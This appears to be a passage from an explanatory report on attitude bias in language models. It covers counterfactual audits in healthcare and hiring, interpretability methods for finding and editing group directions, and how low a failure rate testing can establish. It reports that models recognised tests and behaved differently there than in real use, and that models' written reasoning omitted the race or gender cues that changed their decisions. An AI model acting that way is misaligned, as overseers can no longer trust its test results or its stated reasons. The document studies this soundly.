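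Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, tested three Chinese models, Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan, on 19 cases. They wrote 32 versions of each case, covering every combination of sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance, and ran each version 25 times on each model, producing 45,600 responses. In 11 of the 19 cases, changing the patient's background made a statistically significant difference to how highly the models ranked the correct main diagnosis. With 1,200 responses on each side of a comparison, even a small difference can be statistically significant.

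These changes in ranking mostly had no consistent direction. A label might improve the diagnosis in one case and worsen it in another, which is closer to unpredictable behaviour than to a general tilt against a group. Other results were more consistent, with the models recommending pain medication more often for men and more often referring ethnic minority, low-income and uninsured patients to other hospitals.

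Young and Matthews, by contrast, found no overall difference by race or sex in the treatment of pain. The differences in rated pain were all within one point on a ten-point scale. When they corrected for multiple comparisons separately for each model, the few differences that remained favoured Black patients.

These findings are compatible, because the largest effects in the other studies involve sexuality, gender identity, housing and income. Young and Matthews also cite a triage audit in which homelessness, psychiatric history and substance use led to harmful changes in priority, while race, language and insurance did not. Developers may have worked harder on race and sex than on other characteristics, though none of these studies tests that explanation. Some differences by housing may be warranted, since a homeless patient may find it harder to rest a broken leg or return for a check-up.

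### Evidence from hiring

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models pairs of job applications that were identical except for a typically Black or typically white name. Each model judged about 24,000 pairs at temperature zero. A positive gap means that more of the applicants with white names got through to a phone interview:

| Model | Released | Gap, percentage points |
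|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | −0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | July 2024 | −3.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | −0.16 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) |

For comparison, a field experiment with American employers found a gap of 1.6 points in favour of white names. None of the models released since 2024 significantly favoured white names, and most favoured Black ones. Most also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Favouring a group that has historically faced discrimination is still an attitude bias if the applications are identical. Gao and colleagues describe the change as a reversal between generations of models, but only one of their models dates from 2023, so others from that time may have behaved differently.

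Vohra and Ravikiran found even smaller differences in newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They made 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and triage, using five names for each combination of race and gender. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. In the ranking task, they also hid the comparison among applications of varying quality. Being listed first moved a candidate up 0.11 places in a ranking of four, at least as much as any group gained or lost because of its names.

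One of Vohra and Ravikiran's side tests shows how easily an audit can mistake differences between applications for racial bias. When they reworded the instructions, applicants with Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale, but the two groups had different applications. When they compared scores for the same applications, the difference was 0.01 points.

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten open models for age bias in hiring, before and after post-training. Each model chose between two applicants for jobs in 76 occupations. Post-training reduced the share of older applicants chosen by 3.6 percentage points relative to younger ones, and the shift went against older applicants in eight of the ten models. The researchers signalled age by changing the graduation date. If the rest of the profile stayed the same, older applicants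 may have seemed to have little experience for their age, so part of the effect could be a judgement about their careers.

### How a small shift affects many people

Suppose a name lowers the probability of "yes" by 0.02 for each of 100,000 applicants. If the software samples its answers from these probabilities, about 2,000 more applicants will be rejected, and nobody can tell which ones. At temperature zero, the shift reverses the decision only for applicants whose probability would have been between 0.50 and 0.52. That is also about 2,000 people if the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and more if many applicants are borderline.

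The harm also grows if many employers use similar models. An applicant rejected by one prejudiced recruiter can apply elsewhere, but that helps little if the next employer's software has the same tilt. Bone and colleagues measured how often all the models rejected the same applicant. With two applicants per job, each has about an even chance on average, so ten models deciding independently would all reject someone about 0.1% of the time (0.5¹⁰). The actual rate was 5.6% before post-training and 17.3% afterwards.

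Most of this agreement may not be bias. Post-training also made the models better at choosing the applicant whose skills and experience fitted the job, and models that choose well should often make the same choice. But the share of applicants rejected by every model ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across groups defined by race, gender and age. All the groups had the same underlying profiles, so differences in suitability can't explain that range.

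### Political viewpoints

*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compares models' votes on parliamentary proposals with those of real parties. Leading models consistently voted like left-leaning or centrist parties and showed a clear negative bias against right-wing conservative ones.

Asking a model about its own politics is not a reliable test. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), models placed themselves in the political centre, but their answers to individual statements put them on the libertarian left. Results near the centre can also mislead. The researchers expected the smallest models to land there often because their answers depended only weakly on the statements, and a model that answered at random would look moderate on average.

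An unwarranted tilt is harder to define for views than for patients. The midpoint between two parties isn't automatically neutral, since one party may be right about a factual question. A model that leans left on a questionnaire may also still treat conservatives fairly. A company that uses a model to handle complaints or applications would learn more from testing it on cases that are identical except for political affiliation than from a questionnaire.

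### Where the tilts come from

Language models learn associations from their training text. Resnik points out that "nurse" occurs more often with "she" than with "he", just as it occurs more often with "hospital" than with "theatre". Models also learn to associate words that rarely appear together if both occur near a third word, so a model can learn a stereotype even if few documents state it outright. When Liu and colleagues asked Ernie to invent patients with high blood pressure, 79.2% were men, compared with 42.4% in Chinese survey data.

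Human ratings are another source. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the language model is trained to produce answers that score well. A fairly small group of raters, following the developer's instructions, therefore influences how the model treats everyone. Developers also use *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model imitates example answers. Bone and colleagues could trace the increase in age bias to this stage in the Olmo models because the developer publishes intermediate versions. Comparing the same models before and after post-training, as they did, gives better evidence about the source of a tilt than comparing generations, where the training text may have changed too.

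A proxy, such as an address, can bring a group characteristic into a decision even if nobody states it. One older program used the cost of care to estimate how much care patients needed. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou describes how it systematically underestimated Black patients' needs because its predictions reflected existing inequalities. Removing names and labels from applications may not solve the problem, since Young and Matthews cite work in which nine open models could still infer applicants' demographic identity from their writing.

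Dialect is a well-known proxy for race. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues found that models that described African Americans as passionate, intelligent and ambitious still showed prejudice against text in African American dialect. They concluded that training on human feedback had hidden the racism without removing the underlying stereotypes. The models they tested are now old, but the result explains why a polite answer to a direct question about race is weak evidence of fairness.

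Adding realistic context to a prompt, such as details about the company in a hiring task, can bring back a tilt that is absent from simple tests.

### Can harmful bias be removed?

Resnik argues that it can't be removed from language models as developers now design them. The argument has four steps:

1. A language model's basic training rewards it for matching the probabilities of human text.
2. To match them well, the model has to learn much of the structure behind the text, which includes people's prejudices.
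3. This training doesn't distinguish between what a word means (a nurse works in healthcare), a harmless statistic (a nurse often wears blue at work) and a statistic that is wrong to use in a decision (a nurse is usually a woman).
4. Later training can't fully correct this, because it has to keep the model close to its original state to preserve its abilities, and because the raters have biases of their own.

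The third step is open to challenge. Human text also contains much about which generalisations people consider unfair, so a model could learn that distinction too. Resnik acknowledges having no proof that models fail to learn it, but replies that a model's answers to direct questions can't settle the matter because hidden biases may remain. That reply is reasonable but leaves the third step unproven.

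The hiring results suggest that developers can at least reduce particular tilts, since GPT-5.4 mini showed no significant gap by race or gender. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, found that debiasing algorithms and changes to prompts showed promise. Resnik expects such repairs to become a game of whack-a-mole, in which one bias is fixed and others appear elsewhere. The increase in age bias after post-training and GPT-5's results on mental-health screening both fit this prediction.

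Some critics asked Resnik for evidence of harm outside the laboratory. Resnik found surprisingly few systematic studies, but argued that signs of danger in early tests would be enough to delay a new drug. Courts may provide more evidence. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling doesn't establish that the claims are true.

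Another objection is that people are biased too. Resnik replies that society has long experience of human prejudice and knows roughly what to expect from it, whereas the biases of language models are harder to anticipate. Resnik also argues that developers can change a model's design, and accepts that the conclusion might not hold for models trained on carefully selected text.

Resnik's argument gives good reason to expect some bias in any current model, but no estimate of its size. A tilt too small to change many decisions may be acceptable to a hospital or an employer, so they need to know how large a tilt the tests can rule out. In hiring, Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out an average penalty for Black names of more than 0.052 places in a ranking of four. Their tests of lending and triage were less sensitive and could have missed a penalty more than twice as large.

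## Tracing attitude bias inside the model

A counterfactual test can show that a model treats two groups differently, but not what inside the model causes the difference. To look for the cause, researchers usually find a direction in the activations that represents the group, change the activations along it, and check whether the decisions change.

### Finding a direction and removing it

To study how the triage model responds to a patient's sex, the hospital could take four steps:

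1. Write pairs of messages that differ only in the patient's sex, and record the activations for each.
2. Average the activations for the men's messages and for the women's, and subtract one average from the other. Dividing the result by its length gives a direction, u, of length 1.
3. Check on new messages whether the position along u predicts the patient's sex and the model's decision.
4. Change the activations along u, run the model again, and measure both the gap between the groups and the model's general performance.

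A message's position along u is its *projection*. If v is the list of activations for the message, the projection is

v · u = v₁u₁ + v₂u₂ + v₃u₃ + …

Ablation subtracts the whole projection. A gentler version, affine concept editing, moves every message to the midpoint, b, between the two groups' average projections:

ablation: v′ = v − (v · u)u

affine editing: v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Suppose there are only two activations, which average (6, 3) for the men's messages and (3, −1) for the women's. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so u is (0.6, 0.8). The men's average has a projection of 6 and the women's a projection of 1, so the midpoint is 3.5. A new message with activations (2, 6) has a projection of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 6, the same as the men's average. Affine editing changes its activations to (0.5, 4), with a projection of 3.5. Ablation changes them to (−1.6, 1.2), with a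 projection of 0. Because 0 is below both groups' averages and 3.5 is between them, ablation is more likely to put the model in a state that no real message would cause.

After either edit, all messages have the same projection on this direction, so the model can't use it to tell men from women. The model may still get the patient's sex from other directions, so the hospital has to measure the decisions again.

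### Hiring models that look fair until the test is realistic

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) applied this procedure to hiring. They took 111 real information technology resumes, changed the names to signal race and gender, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination, ranging from a short legal reminder to a detailed set of fairness principles.

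In the simple version of the test, the instructions seemed to work, with gaps between groups of about 2 percentage points or less. The researchers then added a real company's name, location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With details about Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only "yes" or "no". The largest gap averaged over the four instructions was 12 points, and some single combinations of model, context and instruction reached 15. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

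The effects of further changes were hard to predict. When the commercial models had to reason before answering, the gap in the Meta test disappeared. It came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page caused the gap, but the gap was about as large after they deleted that language. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), however, reports that certain words in job adverts reliably trigger gender and racial bias.

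To remove the gap, Karvonen and Marks computed race and gender directions from a separate set of invented decision scenarios. They scaled the directions by how much each activation normally varies, then applied affine editing at every token in every layer. This editing requires access to the activations, so they could do it only for the four open models. The remaining gaps were typically under 1 point and always under 2.5 points.

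The edit also worked on resumes that had no names but mentioned an alumni group. Before the edit, the models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over candidates linked to Georgetown or Emory. These colleges differ in more than race, but the directions came from data unrelated to colleges, which suggests that the directions represent race more generally.

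The cost to general performance, measured on the MMLU knowledge questions, depended on the model:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

Full ablation worked for Mistral and Gemma 2 in early trials, but it damaged the Gemma 3 models so badly that they could not give valid answers.

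These results are good evidence that the hiring decisions depended on the race and gender directions. An edit that damaged the model in general could also shrink a gap, but it would probably have lowered the MMLU scores much more. It would also have changed the share of candidates the models accepted, but in settings without a gap that share moved by at most 1.8 points.

The study covered only two races and two genders, and most of its prompts lacked detailed job descriptions. Gao and colleagues found that biases can also change direction between generations of models, so an employer would have to repeat the measurements for each new model.

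### What the models' written reasoning leaves out

An easier way to diagnose bias would be to read the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Karvonen and Marks tried this in every case where a model that gave reasons showed a statistically significant gap. They searched the reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and neither method found any mention of race or gender.

They also tested Claude Sonnet 4 with its trained reasoning mode switched on, and it interviewed Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. For 63 resumes, its decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, but its reasoning never acknowledged either. Some of these changes may have been ordinary variation between runs, so the reasoning for any one resume may have been honest. But the overall gap is too consistent to be explained by such variation, and the reasoning showed no sign of this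 bias.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) show how a model can justify opposite decisions with the same facts. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 two versions of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one because the applicant's debt was too high for their income, but approved the other because their good credit made the same debt acceptable. Across 2,500 applications, its approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher for members of minority religions. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

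Reasoning that mentions a group isn't proof of bias either. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned applicants' demographics far more often than the other models. For one racial cue, it did so in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions it often added that the information was irrelevant. An auditor who relied on such remarks would suspect Grok first, although GPT-4.1 had more tilts that its reasoning didn't mention.

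*Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found a correlation of less than 0.6 between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answer. At a correlation of 0.6, bias in the reasoning accounts for only 36% of the variation in bias in the answer. Written reasoning can therefore suggest what to test, but if it doesn't mention race, that is very weak evidence that race made no difference.

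Karvonen and Marks suggest that reasoning may be more informative on difficult tasks, where the model needs the written steps to reach an answer. Screening a resume is easy enough that a model can decide first and produce a plausible justification afterwards.

### The expertise direction

A model might also represent members of one group as less competent without treating them differently in a test. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for this in three small open models. They took the average activations for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average for sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". This gave them an "expertise" direction, and projecting activations onto it gives each person an expertise score.

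They then steered the models along this direction while the models judged 111 resumes for an IT job. The table shows the share of candidates hired:

| Model | Steered towards "expert" | Unchanged | Steered towards "novice" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 74.6% | 49.6% | 24.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 78.4% | 78.4% | 52.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.9% | 95.3% | 41.2% |

The direction can affect hiring decisions but doesn't always determine them. In Llama, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, and the researchers found that this model relied more on qualities such as teamwork.

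In a separate test, users asked job-related questions and mentioned their gender, race or income. The larger Gemma model gave high expertise scores to low-income, Hispanic and Black users, while the smaller one scored white and Black users above Hispanic and Asian ones. The language in the models' answers varied in difficulty with the user's income, but hardly at all with race or gender. In the hiring task, too, expertise scores differed between groups, but hiring rates did not differ significantly. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that behavioural tests can understate the distinctions a model makes internally.

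The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence on race and gender is weak because the caption of the paper's main chart reports no significant differences between those groups. The internal differences may also be too small to change many decisions. Suppose steering moves candidates 10 units along the direction and lowers the hiring rate by 25 percentage points, while two groups naturally differ by 0.2 units. If the effect is proportional, this difference would change the hiring rate by 0.5 percentage points, or about one candidate in 200. A better test would shift each candidate by the natural gap between the groups and count how many decisions change.

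A hidden distinction that has no effect in one test could still affect decisions in another setting, so an auditor can use it to decide where to test further. For example, the models that Karvonen and Marks tested had almost no gap until the prompt included details about a company.

### Directions in AI judges

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers, but these AI judges are biased too. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) added seemingly irrelevant remarks to answers and asked seven judges to score them from 1 to 10. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, a note that 87% of earlier reviewers had found an answer unhelpful lowered its score by an average of 1.56 points. Attributing the answer to a member of a group with a bad reputation, such as extremists, lowered the score by 0.94 points. Favourable remarks mostly had little effect, and some lowered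 the score.

The researchers found a direction for each kind of remark in three open judges. Steering along it made a judge mark down answers that contained no such remark, and steering the opposite way restored the original scores of answers that had one. They also steered equally far in random directions, a control that bias studies need, and this shifted the scores at most a tenth as much. Using the direction for a different kind of remark had an intermediate effect, so the directions are partly shared.

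Projections onto these directions also helped predict which answers a judge would mark down. On three benchmarks not used to find the directions, the prediction had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with about 0.63 for a language model that read only the text. Xu and colleagues claim only that the directions are sufficient to control the scores. A judge may normally reach its biased scores through a different mechanism.

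Some of these tilts may also be reasonable. If 87% of reviewers really found an answer unhelpful, that is evidence about its quality. The effect of the author's social group is closer to attitude bias.

### Does representing a group mean using it unfairly?

A triage model may need to represent a patient's sex for good reasons. Pain in the lower abdomen can be a sign of a dangerous pregnancy, and a reply to a patient's husband has to use the right pronoun. Finding a direction in the model's activations that represents the patient's sex is therefore not evidence of discrimination.

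*Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) shows that the information a model represents can differ greatly from the information it uses. The study used sparse autoencoders to find the features in two Gemma 2 models that best predicted whether a hospital patient was Black or white. Only 4.3% of the patients' records stated their race. In both models, the most predictive feature responded to phrases such as "African American" and to stigmatising topics, including cocaine use and, in the smaller model, incarceration.

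Steering with this feature raised the share of patients that the models classified as at risk of becoming belligerent by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Steering with a feature for white patients changed it by −1 and 9 points, respectively. Race never appeared as a reason in the models' explanations. Removing the feature also helped with a simple task, inventing patients with cocaine abuse. The share of these patients that the smaller model made Black fell from 88% to 46%.

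On more realistic tasks, such as judging from a patient's notes whether he might be abusing cocaine, the models responded differently to Black and white patients with the same notes. But switching off seven to nine race-related features had almost no effect, changing the difference between the scores for "yes" and "no" by at most 2.9%. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in long clinical notes, information about race may be spread over many features and mixed with medical concepts. So a feature may explain little of a model's ordinary behaviour even if turning it up has a dramatic effect.

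An instruction not to make assumptions based on race worked better, reducing the difference in four of five tasks. Karvonen and Marks found the opposite, that instructions failed and internal edits worked. The studies used different tasks, models and edits. Karvonen and Marks changed whole directions in every layer, which probably removed more of the information about race than switching off a few features did.

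To get from "the model represents the group" to "the model uses it unfairly", an auditor has to establish several claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The activations carry information about the group | A probe or direction identifies the group in new cases |
| The direction represents the group and not just the wording of the examples | It still works when other cues signal the group |
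| The direction can influence decisions | Steering along it changes decisions much more than steering equally far in a random direction |
| The direction causes the gap in ordinary use | Giving both groups the same projection closes the gap in realistic cases and does little other damage |
| The gap is unwarranted | A medical, legal or moral argument that the group is irrelevant to the decision |

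Karvonen and Marks come closest to covering the whole table. Their edit closed the gap on real resumes, and little could justify that gap because the resumes in each comparison differed only in cues to race or gender. Fuentes and Mueller show that the expertise direction can influence hiring, but not that it disadvantages any group in practice. Experiments on activations cannot establish whether a gap is warranted. For example, removing the direction for sex might close a warranted gap by stopping a triage model from considering pregnancy.

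Failing to find a direction doesn't prove that a model is fair either. The relevant information may be spread over many directions, or the model may represent it in a way that a single line can't capture.

### Repairs that damage something else

Removing one bias can make another worse. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B to assign a race, gender or level of education to a list of professions. They measured race and gender bias by how far the answers departed from an even split, and education bias by comparing the answers with official US statistics. They then used sparse autoencoders to find features linked to the education answers and switched off the top 100 in each layer.

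They chose these features by attribution, which picks the features that most affect the probability of the model's answer, and by correlation, which picks those whose activity rises and falls with a particular label.

| Features removed | Education bias | Gender bias | Race bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by attribution | +75.5% | −9.7% | −9.4% |
| Chosen by correlation | −31% | −4% | +3% |

Removing the features chosen by attribution made the model tend to answer "Bachelor's" whatever the profession. An auditor who measured only gender and race bias would have missed this problem and judged the edit a success.

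Edits for race also gave mixed results. Removing the features that linked names to races cut the racial bias in professions by 34.2% and lowered the model's accuracy at recognising names by only 2.1%. The answers for engineers and developers moved closer to an even split, but those for janitors and carpenters moved further from it. A model that assigned races at random would get a perfect score on the bias measure. The name test partly guards against this, since random answers would fail it.

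Shan and Mueller conclude that stereotypes and knowledge about groups have separate mechanisms. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) found the opposite for gender in Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 7B. Its benchmark contains factual prompts, such as "The sister is nice, isn't…", and stereotyped ones, such as "The nurse is nice, isn't…". Both models use overlapping circuits for the two kinds of prompt. In Llama, a circuit identified from stereotyped prompts was enough to reproduce the model's full performance on one set of factual prompts.

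They then switched off the 50 neurons in Llama that contributed most to stereotyped answers. The average probability of the stereotyped answer fell from 67.7% to 47.0%, but the average probability of the correct answer to factual prompts also fell, from 91.5% to 79.9%. On a benchmark that contains only stereotypes, switching off these neurons would look like an improvement because the drop on factual prompts would not be measured.

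The two studies used different models and tested different knowledge, so they don't directly contradict each other. Shan and Mueller also removed sparse autoencoder features, whereas Veloso and Schütze removed whole neurons. A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so removing one is likely to do more damage than removing a feature. Even in *GKnow*, the stereotyped answers lost about 30% of their probability and the factual ones about 13%, so the overlap is large but not complete.

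Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, showed another way a repair can go wrong. They scored neurons in models of up to 3 billion parameters by how much their activity changed when a prompt mentioned a different group. The score doesn't measure whether a neuron pushes the model towards a stereotype or away from it. For example, if one neuron makes "forgetful" more likely after "the old neighbour" and another makes it less likely by the same amount, both can get the same score, but switching off the second increases the bias. In their experiments, switching off the highest-scoring neurons sometimes reduced bias and sometimes increased it. General performance hardly changed (Llama 3.2 1B kept an average of 99.49% of its scores), so a general benchmark would not have revealed the problem.

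### Tilts that nobody has thought to test

All methods that start from matched inputs need someone to choose the groups first. Karvonen and Marks could remove directions for race and gender because they had examples labelled by race and gender. If a triage model gave lower priority to patients who mention working night shifts, an auditor who compared only men with women would miss the bias.

Sparse autoencoders only partly avoid this problem. Nobody chooses their features in advance, but an autoencoder can have many thousands of them, and someone still has to decide which ones to inspect. Ahsan and Wallace discovered associations they had not specified, such as the one with cocaine, but they began with patients' race, where they already suspected bias.

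An autoencoder can also weaken the signal an auditor is looking for. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) examined models that grade spoken language tests. Sparse autoencoder features made concepts such as gender easier to separate, but they were no better for measuring bias than the original activations. Using these features reduced the models' measured sensitivity to the concepts, most of all in the layers where bias had been clearest.

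Automated audits have found tilts that researchers had not specified, though without looking inside the model. The one by Arcuschin and colleagues works in four steps:

1. A language model reads 30 applications, without seeing any decisions, and suggests characteristics that might influence the outcome.
2. A language model rewrites applications to add or remove each characteristic.
3. The model under test judges both versions, and the software counts how often the decision changes in each direction.
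4. The software keeps the characteristics with a statistically significant effect, unless the tested model cited them as a reason in more than 30% of the changed decisions.

They used this method to test seven models on decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. They found the known biases by gender and race, all of which favoured women and minorities, and some biases that earlier manual audits had not covered. QwQ-32B's interview rate was 4.0 percentage points higher for candidates whose resumes showed that they could speak Spanish, although the job advert didn't ask for it. Two Gemma 3 models had loan approval rates that were 3.5 and 4.8 points higher for applicants who showed good English, and 3.3 and 4.4 points higher for those who wrote formally.

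To check the method, the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour or penalise each of 20 characteristics, which gave 40 hidden biases. The audit detected 34 of them and got the direction right for all 34. It is designed to avoid false alarms, so it probably misses small effects. The rewriting can also change more than the intended characteristic, and a quality check removed 42% of the suggestions for this reason.

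Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic effect on decisions, so someone still has to judge whether each effect is unwarranted. For example, writing formally has little to do with repaying a loan, but speaking Spanish could be useful in some jobs even if the advert doesn't mention it.

A hospital could combine the two approaches by running an automated audit on its triage messages and then looking for a direction for each characteristic the audit flags. This would widen the search beyond the groups that staff suspect are affected. The audit would still miss a bias against night-shift workers if the model that generates the list of characteristics left out night-shift work.

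## Whether an internal diagnosis is enough for high-stakes use

Suppose the hospital has fitted its triage model with an error probe and found the direction that represents a patient's sex. It still has to decide whether to let the model sort patients. The argument for relying on such an internal diagnosis has four premises:

1. High-stakes use needs a bound on how often the model fails dangerously.
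2. Testing alone cannot establish a low enough bound.
3. Understanding how the model works could help to establish one.
4. Present interpretability methods supply that understanding.

Someone who accepts all of this except the claim about present methods should conclude that the hospital either can't rely on the model yet or needs safeguards that don't depend on such understanding.

### Why a bound, and how low

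The demand for a bound on the failure rate comes from engineers who work on systems such as aircraft controls. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025), a report for the research institute SRI, Bloomfield and Rushby welcome recent improvements in the reliability of AI but deny that these amount to assurance. For them, assurance requires good reasons to believe that harmful failures will stay below a stated rate, such as one in a million uses. If the harm from each failure is fixed, the only way to limit the risk is to limit how often failures happen.

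A claim of this kind has to be specific. Pan, Hong and Xie (*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, 2026) ask for a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence. For triage, the claim might be that, among adults who write in English about new symptoms, the model rates fewer than 1 in 100,000 urgent patients as routine. Average accuracy on a benchmark can't support such a claim.

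How low the bound should be is debatable. Bloomfield and Rushby cite Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said that even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars would be a disaster in Germany, where about 3,200 people die on the roads each year. They think it plausible that driverless cars will have to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. But their claim is mainly a prediction about public opinion. Cutting deaths to 320 would save 2,880 lives a year, which is a strong reason to accept the cars.

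One objection to the demand is that society approves drugs and human experts largely on outcomes. Doctors prescribed some medicines for decades before anyone knew how they worked, and hospitals hire doctors based on examinations and supervised practice. If none of 3,000 patients in a drug trial has a certain side effect, the trial rules out only rates above about 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. It seems inconsistent to accept that limit for a drug but insist on a failure rate of one in a billion for software.

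The objection is a good argument against extreme bounds, but not against bounds in general, since the trial provides one. Past outcomes are also a weaker guide for a model than for a drug or a doctor, because a supplier can replace a model overnight, while a drug's chemistry stays the same. Doctors also often make different mistakes, but if a thousand hospitals use the same model, one fault can harm patients in all of them.

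### How many clean tests a low failure rate takes

As with rare outputs, ruling out a failure rate of p with 95% confidence takes about 3/p independent tests without a failure. The table applies this to a hospital that receives 200,000 messages a year, using Bloomfield and Rushby's rough labels for levels of assurance.

| Failure rate to rule out | Assurance | Failure-free tests | Time to receive that many messages |
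|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | weak | 3,000 | under a week |
| 1 in a million | modest | 3 million | 15 years |
| 1 in a billion | strong | 3 billion | 15,000 years |

If one test fails, the number of tests needed to show a failure rate of one in a million rises by almost 60%, from 3 million to about 4.7 million.

For commercial aircraft, the target is about one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Bloomfield and Rushby use a rule of thumb to show why testing can't confirm that a system meets it. After n hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another n hours without one is only about 50%. Even 50% confidence that the next billion hours will be free of failures would therefore take about a billion hours of testing, or 115,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take over a century.

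The rule follows from treating every failure rate as equally plausible beforehand. The chance that the next m uses are free of failures, after n that were, is then about

n / (n + m)

If the triage model handled 200,000 test messages without a dangerous error, it would have a 50% chance of handling the next year's 200,000 messages without one. To raise that chance to 95%, the hospital would need 3.8 million test messages without a dangerous error, since 3.8 / (3.8 + 0.2) = 0.95.

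According to Bloomfield and Rushby, even a target of 1 in 1,000 is demanding in practice. The tests have to be a random sample of the situations the system will meet in use, and someone has to judge every result correctly. If a doctor took one minute per message, marking 3 million tests would take 50,000 hours, or about 28 working years. The future also has to resemble the past, and Pan and colleagues point out that test evidence may stop being valid whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change. If the supplier updates the model every three months, the hospital handles only 50,000 messages between updates, and finding no failures in them rules out only failure rates above about 1 in 17,000.

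Developers have the same problem on a larger scale. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* states that nobody can put a model in every situation it might encounter, so the company relies on tests in more limited settings. A model may recognise a test and change its behaviour. In one study, models prone to "metagaming", roughly guessing what a test is for, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although OpenAI had expected test recognition to make models look better than they are. The models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the results were useful for comparing models even though they gave inaccurate failure rates for each one.

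Whether testing is enough therefore depends on how low a failure rate it must rule out. If a nurse reads every message and the model only suggests what order to read them in, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may be enough, and the 3,000 well-chosen tests this takes are feasible. Testing alone is not enough where the model acts by itself and a rare failure can kill someone.

### What understanding adds to testing

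Aircraft engineers don't rely on tests alone to establish safety. They also examine how the system works and look for faults in its design, and what they find affects how much confidence they can draw from tests without failures. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of engineers who are 95% confident that a system contains no faults. After n tests without failure, these engineers can expect another 10n uses without failure.

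That prior confidence raises the chance from 9%, which is n / (n + 10n) in the formula above, to at least 96%, even if the remaining 5% of probability falls on the failure rate that is worst for the engineers. The triage model would then need only 20,000 clean tests to support a year of 200,000 messages.

That 96% depends almost entirely on whether the engineers had good reason to be 95% sure that the system has no faults. If they did, there is at least a 95% chance that it won't fail, even without any tests. The tests serve mainly as a check, because a serious fault would probably show up in them.

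Operators can also build confidence gradually. Few aircraft of a new type fly in the first year, so the maker may need assurance for only 100,000 hours at first, which takes 10,000 hours of testing. Each year without failure adds to the evidence that the next will be safe. The safety researcher Philip Koopman objects that this exposes early users to more risk, but he accepts the method if there was already confidence in the design. A hospital that began using a model in one ward without understanding it would not meet that condition.

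Sharkey and colleagues hope that interpretability will eventually provide greater assurance about how AI systems behave. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the understanding this requires infeasible for present AI, because its inner workings come from training rather than an engineer's design. They also call proposals for AI with guaranteed safety speculative.

Random sampling adds another obstacle. The softmax function gives every token a probability above zero, so a model that samples from the full distribution always has some chance of answering "routine" to a patient with a heart attack. Because such a model can't be strictly free of faults, an analyst would have to show that the total probability of dangerous answers is negligible across all the messages patients might send. That is harder than finding the cause of one wrong answer.

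### Models that need no separate explanation

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, agrees that people need to understand the models behind such decisions, but wants them to do so by choosing interpretable models. An interpretable model has a restricted form, such as a short list of rules, that lets people follow how it reaches each result. The common alternative in 2018 was to keep a black box, a model too complicated or secret to follow, and build a second model to explain it.

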